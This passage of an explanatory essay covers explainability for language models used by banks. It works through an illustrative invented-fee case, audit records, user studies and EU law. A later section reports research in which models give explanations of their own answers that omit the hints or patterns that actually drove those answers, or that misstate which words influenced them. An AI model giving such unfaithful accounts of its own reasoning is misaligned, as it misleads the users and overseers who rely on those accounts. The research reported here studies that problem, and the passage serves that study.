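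The bulletin also withdrew the OCC's 2021 handbook, which did address explainability. For models that were hard to evaluate, the handbook called for a judgement on whether the level of explainability suited the model's use. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025) had cited the handbook as an example for other regulators.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues give the fullest advice on records among these sources. Their paper comes from the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks, but the views are their own. They recommend using several explanation methods for a complex model, because one may not be informative enough. Where a model has a large impact, they want validation reports to describe how the bank has dealt with explainability, in enough detail for a supervisor to assess why the model made specific predictions.

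The paper also describes how regulators differ widely in their treatment of models that a bank gets from another company. Japan's Financial Services Agency accepts that a bank may have to validate such a model with the best information available. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates requires a bank to treat any model it doesn't fully understand as unfit for purpose. A strict reading of the UAE rule would exclude almost every rented language model. In a 2024 survey of UK financial firms that the paper cites, about half of respondents had only a partial understanding of the AI they used, mainly because other companies supplied it.

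### A heat map with a caption

An entry like this one would satisfy the wording of NIST's action:

> **Explainability.** We applied Integrated Gradients to the assistant. The heat map shows that the model focuses on the relevant charges when it summarises a contract.

Suppose the map comes from Ms Berg's contract and its darkest patch is the late-payment clause. The map may show the fault, since the late-payment charge has nothing to do with early repayment, but the caption presents it as reassuring. Readers can't tell that from the entry, because it doesn't include the summary or mention that the summary was wrong.

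The entry also omits the output token, the score and the reference input, and changing any of these could change the map. It doesn't record whether the model's own earlier words could receive credit, or whether the analyst made several maps and chose the clearest. The phrase "when it summarises a contract" generalises from one example to all contracts, which NIST's MS-2.5-001 warns against.

The entry also didn't affect any decision. The bank would have acted the same way if the map had highlighted the heading or the customer's address.

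### A completed record for the 23-euro fee

The record below covers the same contract, and all its numbers are illustrative. The bank runs an open-weight model on its own machines, so the analyst can compute log-probabilities.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| **Question** | Why does the assistant state an early repayment fee in summaries of Ms Berg's contract, when clause 9 lets her repay early at no cost? |
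| **Setting** | Output: "There is an early repayment fee of 23 euros". Score: log-probability of "an" minus that of "no". Held fixed: the summary up to "There is". Eligible for credit: the 60 clauses, and the bank's instructions except the request for a summary |
| **Model version** | Name and checksum of the weights file; compression setting; version 12 of the bank's instructions; dates of the tests |
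| **Method** | Leave-one-out to rank the clauses, then new summaries of edited contracts. Prediction, written between the two stages: deleting the late-payment clause will at least halve the rate of invented fees |
| **Parameters** | Whole clauses deleted; same sampling settings as in normal use; versions of the contract run in mixed order |
| **Samples** | 1,000 new summaries for each of five versions; one summary for each of 400 other contracts, drawn at random from last month's |
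| **Controls** | Leave-one-out scores of the other 59 clauses; deletion of an unrelated clause of similar length |
| **Result** | Deleting the late-payment clause lowered the score by 1.79, and deleting any other clause lowered it by at most 0.21. The rate of invented fees fell from 36% to 5%, a difference of 31 percentage points (95% confidence interval 28 to 34) |
| **Checks** | Neutral text in place of the clause had nearly the same effect as deletion. A gradient map ranked the heading "Fees and charges" first, but deleting the heading did not change the score. The rule that detects fees caught 98% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of correct summaries |
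| **Not shown** | Why 5% of summaries still state a fee without the clause; how the model confuses the two charges internally; whether the finding applies to other models or to later versions |
| **Decision** | Staff check the charges in every summary before it goes out. The bank labels late-payment charges separately in the text it gives the assistant, then tests 400 new contracts. It corrects the summaries of affected customers |

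The results for the five versions belong in the record too:

| Version of the contract | Summaries that state an early repayment fee, out of 1,000 | Most common amount |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 360 | 23 euros |
| Late-payment clause deleted | 50 | 40 euros |
| Late-payment clause replaced with "This clause is not in use" | 58 | 40 euros |
| Unrelated clause of similar length deleted | 352 | 23 euros |
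| Late-payment charge changed from 23 to 31 euros | 355 | 31 euros |

The last row is the best evidence that the number comes from this clause, because the amount in the summary changes with the amount in the clause. The analyst chose 31 euros because no other charge in the contract has that value, whereas 40 euros would have been ambiguous because changing the payment date already costs that much. The unrelated deletion lowered the rate by less than one percentage point, which is well within the range of chance, so the large fall isn't a general effect of shortening the contract.

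To see how widespread the problem was, staff checked the summaries of the 400 other contracts against the contracts themselves and found an invented early repayment fee in 16 (4%). The analyst then ran each of these 16 contracts 50 more times with the late-payment clause and 50 times without it, excluding the original summaries from the comparison. Deleting the clause at least halved the rate of invented fees in 13 of the 16 contracts. The other three are recorded as unexplained.

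The checksum in the "Model version" field is a short code computed from the weights file, and it changes whenever the file changes. A bank that rents its model can't compute one, so it has to rely on the provider's version name and the dates of its own tests. It should also save the outputs, because the provider may withdraw that version before anyone repeats the work. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues mention that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models includes a documentation form for developers, so the bank can ask its provider for the completed form.

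If the model returned only text, the score in the record would be the rate of invented fees rather than a log-probability, but the five-version comparison would stay the same. Under NIST's MS-1.1-009, the bank would add that it could not use gradients or hidden states because the provider doesn't supply them. This note is more useful than an empty field, which might mean that nobody tried.

The heading is worth keeping in the record even though it turned out not to matter. If the analyst left out every result that conflicted with the conclusion, an auditor would overestimate how well the methods agreed. A later analyst might also obtain the same gradient map, conclude that the heading causes the error, and repeat work the bank has already done.

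Only some odd sentences warrant a record this long. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite four considerations from Canada's banking supervisor and the Global Risk Institute: what needs explaining, who the explanation is for, how much is at stake and how complex the model is. The effort is justified for an invented charge in a document that customers rely on, but not for an awkward phrase in an internal memo.

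The bank should also decide in advance when the record expires. A new model, a new version of the instructions or a new contract template could each remove the error or cause another. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that it is unclear what regulators would count as a change to an AI model, particularly one that updates automatically. The bank can avoid this question by rerunning the five contract versions as a standard test after every update, however small.

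### Do such records give unearned assurance?

The record for the fee required 7,000 summaries, 900 of which staff read by hand. From this work, the bank learned which repair to try. From the 4% error rate alone, it would have known that something was wrong, but not whether to replace the model, rewrite the instructions or change how it presents the contract. The comparison of the five versions suggests that the late-payment clause causes the errors, and rewording that clause is much cheaper than changing the model. The record also gives a supervisor a specific claim to dispute, since anyone with the model and the five contracts can repeat the test.

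An explanation can make a system look safer without making it safer. Someone who reads the risk assessment sees a named method, a figure and a confidently worded sentence, and may assume that the bank understands its assistant. Besides unfaithful explanations, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn of explanations that change sharply when the input changes slightly, or that fail to hold for a wider population. There is no accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct or complete. The paper cites Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), who showed that manipulated explanations of an opaque model can win users' trust.

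Requiring explanations could encourage firms to record unreliable ones. Many guidelines on model risk call for closer scrutiny of riskier models, and a model that is hard to explain will probably get a higher risk rating. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues call it somewhat ironic that explainability then matters most for the models that lack it. A bank with such a model has the strongest incentive to record an explanation, even a poor one. Their paper also summarises international guidance for insurance supervisors, which suggests that insurers could deploy complex AI if they also deploy tools such as Shapley values or LIME, while recognising the limits of those tools. SHAP did poorly in tests by Bilodeau and colleagues, so an insurer could meet this condition and still have no reliable answer to the question its supervisor cares about.

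The value of a required result depends largely on whether it could have come out badly. An analyst could write "the model focuses on the relevant charges" under almost any heat map. The prediction in the bank's record could have failed, since deleting the clause might have left the rate at 36%. The bank would then have had to look for another cause and delay the repair. A rule that required a written prediction, a control and a stated consequence would exclude the captioned heat map and keep the useful part of the record. NIST's action requires none of these, so an organisation that follows it has to add them.

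This only partly answers the objection. A reader who skips the "Not shown" field can still take a sound finding about one clause as proof that the bank understands the assistant in general.

There is also a case for not insisting on explanations. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that regulators could allow a complex model that falls slightly short of an explainability standard if it clearly performs better than simpler ones. In return, the bank would need other safeguards, such as frequent tests of whether outputs remain stable, human oversight, and an automatic way to stop the model in extreme situations. Some of these safeguards protect customers even when the explanation is wrong. For example, staff who compare every charge with the contract will catch an invented fee even if the bank has blamed the wrong clause for it. A bank that can afford either explanations or these checks, but not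 both, should therefore pay for the checks.

### Error rates and source checks

NIST defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how serious its consequences would be. The explanation of the 23-euro fee provides neither. The 36% rate applies to one contract, which the bank examined because a summary of it was wrong. The likelihood for customers in general comes from the random sample of 400 contracts, where the rate was 4%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2.5% to 6.4%. If the bank sends 20,000 summaries, it should expect about 800 invented fees, with a plausible range of 500 to 1,300.

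The seriousness depends on what customers do with the false information. Some may pay a charge that they don't owe. Others may decide against repaying early and so pay months of unnecessary interest, which could cost them far more than 23 euros. The bank can estimate these losses from its loan records and from conversations with affected customers, but not from any analysis of the model.

An explanation can't replace a source check. Comparing each charge in the summary with the contract catches kinds of errors that nobody has thought to explain. It also catches numbers that the model copied wrongly while relying heavily on the right clause, an error that would leave the attribution looking correct.

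The repair needs its own measurement as well. Suppose the bank relabels the charges and finds no invented fee in the 400 new contracts. The rate may still not be zero. If the true rate is *r*, the chance of a clean sample of *n* contracts is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the sample hasn't ruled out with 95% confidence:

*r* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 400 contracts, this limit is about 0.75%, so there could still be 150 invented fees in 20,000 summaries. To lower the limit to 0.1%, the bank would need a sample of about 3,000 with no invented fees. Staff would have to read all of them, so the bank may prefer to keep checking the charges in every summary for a few more months and use those checks as the larger sample.

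## Explaining outputs to people without technical training

Ms Berg will probably never read the bank's record of the 23-euro fee. She wants to know whether she owes the money, whether the rest of her summary is right, and what to do if she has already paid. She can't learn any of this from an attribution score. Some user studies also suggest that explanations can make people more willing to accept a wrong answer.

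### What people can do with each kind of result

A developer who learns that the assistant misread the late-payment clause can label the charge more clearly and run the test again. A customer can't change the assistant, but she can read part of her contract, ask for a correction, complain, or stop relying on the summary. A patient can ask a doctor to check a record, and an official can go back to the original file before deciding a claim. An explanation is useful to these people if it helps them take one of these steps.

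| Result | What someone could do with it | What they still wouldn't know |
|---|---|---|
| A heat map from gradients | Look up the darkest passage | Whether the passage counted for or against the answer, unless the map shows signs |
| Occlusion: "Most of the false fees disappear without the late-payment clause" | Read the clause and see whether it supports the fee | How the model came to misread the clause |
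| A counterfactual prompt: "When we changed a detail about you, the result changed" | Challenge the result, if the detail shouldn't matter | Whether any other small edit would have done the same |
| Embedding analysis: "Most of the false fees come from one contract template" | Decide which cases to review first | What happened in any one case |

Suppose a hospital's AI assistant writes that a patient is allergic to penicillin, and occlusion gives the highest score to the sentence "Mother allergic to penicillin". The score correctly shows where the statement came from, but not why the model transferred the mother's allergy to the patient, or that the statement is false. The sentence "Patient allergic to penicillin" could have scored just as high. The score helps only if it leads the doctor to read the sentence, which reveals the mistake.

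A score also can't show whether an influence was proper. Occlusion can measure how much the patient's postcode affects the assistant's advice, but whether it should affect the advice is a medical and legal question. This matters most when an official uses the output to decide about someone else. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, recalls the Dutch childcare benefit cases, in which authorities relied on opaque risk assessments that contributed to discrimination against families. A heat map would have helped those families only if an official had the time and authority to overrule the result.

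### How people read highlighted words

People can misread a heat map even when its scores are accurate. *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (2022) asked crowd-workers without technical training to rate how important words were according to the highlighting. The ratings varied with word length, sentence length and the number of heat maps the person had already seen, although only the scores should have mattered. Adjusting the display could compensate for the effects of word length and repeated exposure.

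Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, found that how important a word seems to readers also depends on how the words beside it are highlighted, and that left and right neighbours have different effects. In clause 9, "no" could therefore look more or less important than "cost" even if the two had the same score. Jacovi and colleagues question whether heat maps should score single words. The bank would do better to name a whole clause when explaining an output to a customer.

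More accurate scores don't necessarily help people understand an AI's decisions. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) tested whether people predict those decisions better when a heat map is more correct. It used charts of measurements over time, so that participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge, and made some maps less correct by shifting the highlighted region away from the part that mattered. Predictions were close to chance with maps that were 70% or 55% correct, and a difference in correctness didn't always produce a difference in understanding. Readers of a contract can also use the meaning of the words, so the result may not carry over to text. In a test with text, though, heat maps barely helped Yin and Neubig's ten graduate students predict GPT-2's outputs.

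Readers can't tell whether an attribution map is faithful to the model from how sensible it looks. Basu and Chakraborty found that attributions closer to the words people had marked as important weren't more faithful.

### Do explanations help people catch wrong answers?

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments with lay people. In it, 308 US adults each answered eight difficult factual questions with help from a fictional assistant called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. The answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. The explanations gave supporting details for the answer, as a chatbot normally does, but did not describe how the model had produced it.

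| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with an answer, whether it was right or wrong. Sources were the only addition that clearly helped with both kinds of answer. Agreement with wrong answers is high in the first row because of the choice of questions, which fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly.

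Some wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One of Theta's explanations included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave Brazil's population as 213 million out of 430 million. Participants agreed with 70% of the wrong answers whose explanations contained such contradictions and 83% of those with consistent explanations. An explanation can therefore expose a mistake, but only if the mistake is visible in the explanation itself. The assistant's claim that clause 9 sets a fee of 23 euros contains no contradiction, so a customer would have to open the contract to find the error.

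Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a link to the source. When Theta was wrong, participants who clicked gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't click. Some of that gap may reflect differences between people who check and people who don't. The bank could make checking easier by printing the relevant clause beside each charge in the summary.

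A smaller experiment tested the kinds of explanation that current reasoning models produce. For *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) recruited high-school graduates who knew some science but probably couldn't solve problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each judged eight answers by the model DeepSeek R1, four of them wrong. There were five groups of 25 people:

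| What participants saw besides the problem and answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is correct. Their figures only partly support this, because seeing the full reasoning didn't make people accept more wrong answers. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so two groups would have to differ by roughly 14 percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Showing both sides may well help, but a 7-point difference from so few people doesn't establish that.

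Their participants also rated whether the text helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They said yes 83% of the time for the one-sided arguments and 57% of the time for the full reasoning. Yet a different model, DeepSeek V3, had written the one-sided arguments after the AI answered, so they were not part of the process that participants felt they understood.

In *LLM4Trust* (2026), 20 volunteers answered 12 questions about trust evaluation with and without a model's explanations. The explanations improved accuracy by 29% and confidence by 25%. The sample was small, and the volunteers may have trusted wrong answers more even though their overall accuracy improved.

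### What practitioners report

People who work with language models can do more with an attribution than people without technical training can, and they generally like having one. But studies of practitioners have mostly measured their opinions.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues asked 88 machine-learning practitioners at a large technology company which of two ways of highlighting a news article better explained a model's summary. Between 55% and 60% chose highlighting based on BERTScore, a measure of text similarity. About 35% chose highlighting based on log-probability scores, which had done best in the paper's automated tests. The practitioners' preference therefore doesn't show which scores were more faithful, and the researchers say the survey measured perception.

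In *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks*, Vitale, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) surveyed 37 people about FeatureSHAP, which gives Shapley-style scores to meaningful parts of a prompt or program. Eighteen were PhD students, eight were master's students and seven worked in industry. The respondents looked at six examples and gave median ratings of 4 out of 5 for both faithfulness and usefulness.

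If the requirement to ignore capital letters scores near zero, a programmer can check that part of the code or reword the prompt. But the survey didn't test whether participants found more bugs or predicted the model better. One participant warned that they might instead accept code because it handled the highlighted requirements well, and overlook the others. Ms Berg could make the same mistake if the bank highlighted one clause and she stopped reading there.

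An experiment that used a language model in place of human readers suggests why highlights may do little to help people predict a model's behaviour. In *Investigating LLM-as-a-Judge for Explanation Evaluation*, Urban (2026) asked a judge model which of five summaries a particular older model had written. The judge was right 6.4% of the time without attributions and at most 8.6% with them, while random guessing would have been right 20% of the time. It nearly always picked the most fluent summary, so the test was unlikely to reveal any benefit from attributions. But Urban also noticed that the summaries often drew on the same opening sentences of an article, so highlighting those sentences showed where the content came from but not what distinguished the older model's summary.

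### The model's own account

Most people see only the model's own explanation of its output, never an attribution. They see it either because they asked for reasons or because the app displays some of the model's reasoning.

Doubts about models' explanations of their own answers go back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023). Turpin and colleagues arranged the worked examples in a prompt so that the right answer was always option A. The models then tended to choose A for new questions and gave reasons that didn't mention the pattern. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) describes a similar test on models that reason before answering. Chen and colleagues put hints in the questions and looked at cases where a hint had changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, both now outdated, mentioned the hint in 25% and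 39% of these cases, respectively.

More recent evidence is kinder to self-explanations. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, which found that models' explanations help other models predict their answers, covered 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and 7,000 pairs of similar cases. It measures the benefit as a share of the possible improvement:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

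If an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 80%, the gain is 33%, because accuracy rose by 10 of a possible 30 percentage points. The 18 models' gains ranged from 11% to 37%. Models' explanations of their own answers also helped more than explanations that other models wrote for the same answers, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that models have some information about their own behaviour that an outsider lacks.

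However, depending on the model, about 5% to 15% of the explanations led all the predictors to the wrong guess. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and steering it into four women. It chose not to steer, and explained that it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to steer.

People may benefit less than language models do from a model's explanations of its own answers. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. The volunteers were right 61.4% of the time without its explanations and 63.4% with them. Language models doing the same task improved by about 15 or 31 percentage points, depending on the model. A two-point gain on about 700 predictions could easily be chance,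 though Hong and Roth describe the explanations as helpful for people too. The volunteers' confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, and persuasive but irrelevant details sometimes led them to abandon correct predictions.

*Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (November 2026) tested whether models can identify the words that affect their output. Jiang, Lei and colleagues removed one word at a time from the text before a given point in a model's reasoning. If removing a word changed the most probable next word, they asked the same model whether that removal would make a difference. In one example, the model answered that removing "and" would change nothing, but removing it lowered the probability of "complete" from 14.4% to 8.5%, which left "significant" as the most probable next word at 12.1%.

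Across three sets of questions, two Qwen models wrongly denied the effect of 31% to 80% of such words, and two Gemma models denied 11% to 46%. Jiang and colleagues also tested prompt words whose removal noticeably changed the probability of the whole response, and the models denied the influence of 9% to 68% of them.

The models may have been right more often than these figures suggest. "Complete" and "significant" were nearly tied, so a tiny disturbance could reverse their order. In the second test, the question was whether removing the word would change the response's claim or numbers, and a response can become less probable without either changing. A more informative result is that the models' verdicts largely agreed with those of two outside models and human annotators, none of whom could observe the effect on the model's probabilities. On questions about single words, the models seem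 to have used the text to judge what ought to matter, as a reader would.

A self-explanation can thus give a useful idea of the general criteria behind an answer but be wrong about which words produced it. Monteiro Paes and colleagues also report that their attributions were more faithful than models' self-explanations. The bank therefore shouldn't tell Ms Berg that the assistant's account gives the cause of the error.

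### What EU law requires

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people rights over fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. They can ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. Where the law permits such a decision, they can also contest the result and have a person intervene. Lawyers long disagreed about whether these rights amount to a right to an explanation, because the word "explanation" appears only in a non-binding recital. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that Selbst and Powles argued in 2017 that the rights, taken together, required explanation in practice.

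The EU Court of Justice clarified the right to an explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month after an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the customer was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the personal data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. In a case like this, it may be enough to tell people to what extent different data would have changed the result. If a company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the authority or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

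A heat map of 20,000 tokens would probably help a reader without technical training no more than a formula would. A statement about what would have happened with different data is much closer to a counterfactual prompt, but it needs care with a language model because changing one fact in a text also changes the wording. A credit score, by contrast, typically comes from separate fields such as income and debts, so an analyst can change one without changing the others.

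After the earlier test of Ms Berg's gender, the bank could truthfully write to her, "If you had been Mr Anders Berg, the false fee would have appeared in 44% of summaries instead of 36%." She would conclude that gender made the difference. But the control edit, which replaced her name with another woman's, raised the rate to 43%, so the bank has to report that result as well.

The words "actually applied" matter too. An explanation the model generates afterwards is weak evidence of how it used someone's data, so a company that passed on that explanation without testing it would be taking a legal risk.

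None of this gives Ms Berg a right to an explanation of her summary, because a summary isn't a decision about her. It would be different if a model scored her loan application. In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, the Court held that even a score from an outside agency can count as an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation that applies even if the decision isn't fully automated. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on output from most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The Digital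 Omnibus postponed the main duties for these systems to December 2027, so an organisation should take legal advice on how far people can already use this right.

Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide a right to an explanation. Górski argues that it doesn't cover credit scoring, because the Consumer Credit Directive entitles applicants to a clear and comprehensible explanation whenever their assessment involves automated processing. Article 86 is likely to matter more in areas such as recruitment.

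It also concerns the system's role in a procedure, not its calculations. An employer could answer that a model ranked the applications by experience, a manager read the top 20, and this applicant lacked a required licence. This answer contains no attribution scores, but before writing it, the employer should have tested whether the ranking depended on experience.

### Explanation or justification

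Górski goes further and argues that technical explanations are the wrong thing to give consumers. Telling a rejected applicant that being 55 contributed 40% to the decision gives them nothing they can act on. Adding that a 50-year-old would have got the loan doesn't help much, since nobody can become younger, but advice to cancel some credit cards might. Figures for the model as a whole can also mislead, because income may carry half the weight overall even though credit history decided this case.

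The paper compares the lender to a judge. People expect a judge to give reasons that the facts and the law support, not to report which neurons fired. Górski calls this standard justifiability and wants lenders to set out the facts, the relevant rules and an argument that connects them. He cites studies in which lawyers were unsure what to make of passages that an AI had highlighted.

One objection is that a lender can justify a decision it made for another reason. Suppose a model rejects an applicant because of a postcode that stands in for ethnicity. The lender might still cite the applicant's low income as a lawful-sounding reason. Górski's account of what explanations are for includes this kind of case, since evidence that a model discriminates by age can help someone challenge it in court. A lender can only give an honest justification if someone has checked what the decision depended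 on.

Another response is to improve the explanations. Alon, Zimerman and Wolf (2026), in *Faithful Serum*, found that models' written explanations often failed tests with changed inputs. They used token scores from an attribution method to guide the model's attention while it wrote its explanation, which made the explanations significantly more faithful without further training. A customer could then read ordinary sentences instead of a heat map. This method addresses the form and accuracy of explanations, but it can't make an improper reason acceptable.

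Górski's standard gives the right outcome for the 23-euro fee. No clause justifies an early repayment fee, so the bank must withdraw the statement. It can do this before it knows what caused the error, but it needs the attribution to prevent another error.

### A plain statement for Ms Berg

The bank's record gives the result in technical terms: "Deleting the late-payment clause lowered the log-probability of 'an' minus that of 'no' by 1.79. The rate of invented fees fell from 36% to 5%, a difference of 31 percentage points (95% confidence interval 28 to 34)." The letter to Ms Berg could read:

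> The summary we sent you was wrong. **You can repay your loan early at no cost**, as clause 9 of your contract states. The 23-euro fee it mentioned almost certainly came from the charge for late payments. When we changed that charge to 31 euros in a copy of your contract, the most common false fee also became 31 euros. We had the computer program summarise your contract 1,000 times, and 360 of the summaries contained a false fee. When we removed the late-payment clause, 50 out of 1,000 still did. So the clause explains most of these errors but not all, and we don't know exactly why the program misread it. We tested only the early repayment fee, but a member of staff has checked the other charges in your summary against your contract, and we enclose a corrected summary. If you paid this fee, or put off repaying your loan because of it, please call us so that we can put things right.

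The letter gives the correction first because it matters most and doesn't depend on any analysis of the model. For its explanation, the letter relies mostly on the 31-euro test, which a reader can follow without knowing what a probability score is. The counts show the remaining uncertainty more plainly than a confidence interval would. The letter avoids saying that the program "focused on" or "thought about" a clause, because the tests didn't show that.

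### Testing whether readers understood

Asking people whether the letter was clear isn't enough, because Palod's participants felt best informed by texts that came from another model. The bank should ask questions with right and wrong answers. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes forward simulation, in which someone predicts an output from an input and its explanation, from counterfactual simulation, in which the input then changes. Counterfactual simulation suits this letter, since the reader already knows what the original summary stated. The bank could ask:

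1. Do you have to pay 23 euros to repay your loan early? (No.)
2. Another customer's contract charges 50 euros for late payment. If the program invents an early repayment fee for that customer, what amount is most likely? (50 euros.)
3. Could the program invent a fee for a contract without a late-payment charge? (Yes.)
4. Do the tests in this letter show that the program gets interest rates right? (No.)

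The fourth question checks whether the explanation has led readers to trust the assistant more than they should. Readers should also state how confident they are in each answer, because Hong and Roth's volunteers became much more confident while their predictions hardly improved.

The bank should recruit customers rather than its own staff and assign each one at random to a version: the full letter, a letter with only the correction, or perhaps a letter with a heat map. With about 80 people per version, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 80% in correct answers to one question.

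A second test can measure whether the explanation helps people spot errors. Each participant gets several new summaries alongside the contracts, some with a false charge, and decides which charges to accept. The bank should report acceptance of true and false charges separately, because an explanation that makes people accept everything would raise acceptance of true charges and look like a success on that figure alone. Small effects take many more judgments to detect. Distinguishing 55% acceptance of false charges from 50% takes nearly 1,600 judgments for each version, and more if each person judges several summaries.

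If the paragraphs about the cause don't improve the answers, or if they make people trust unchecked figures, the bank should send only the correction and make the full explanation available to anyone who asks.
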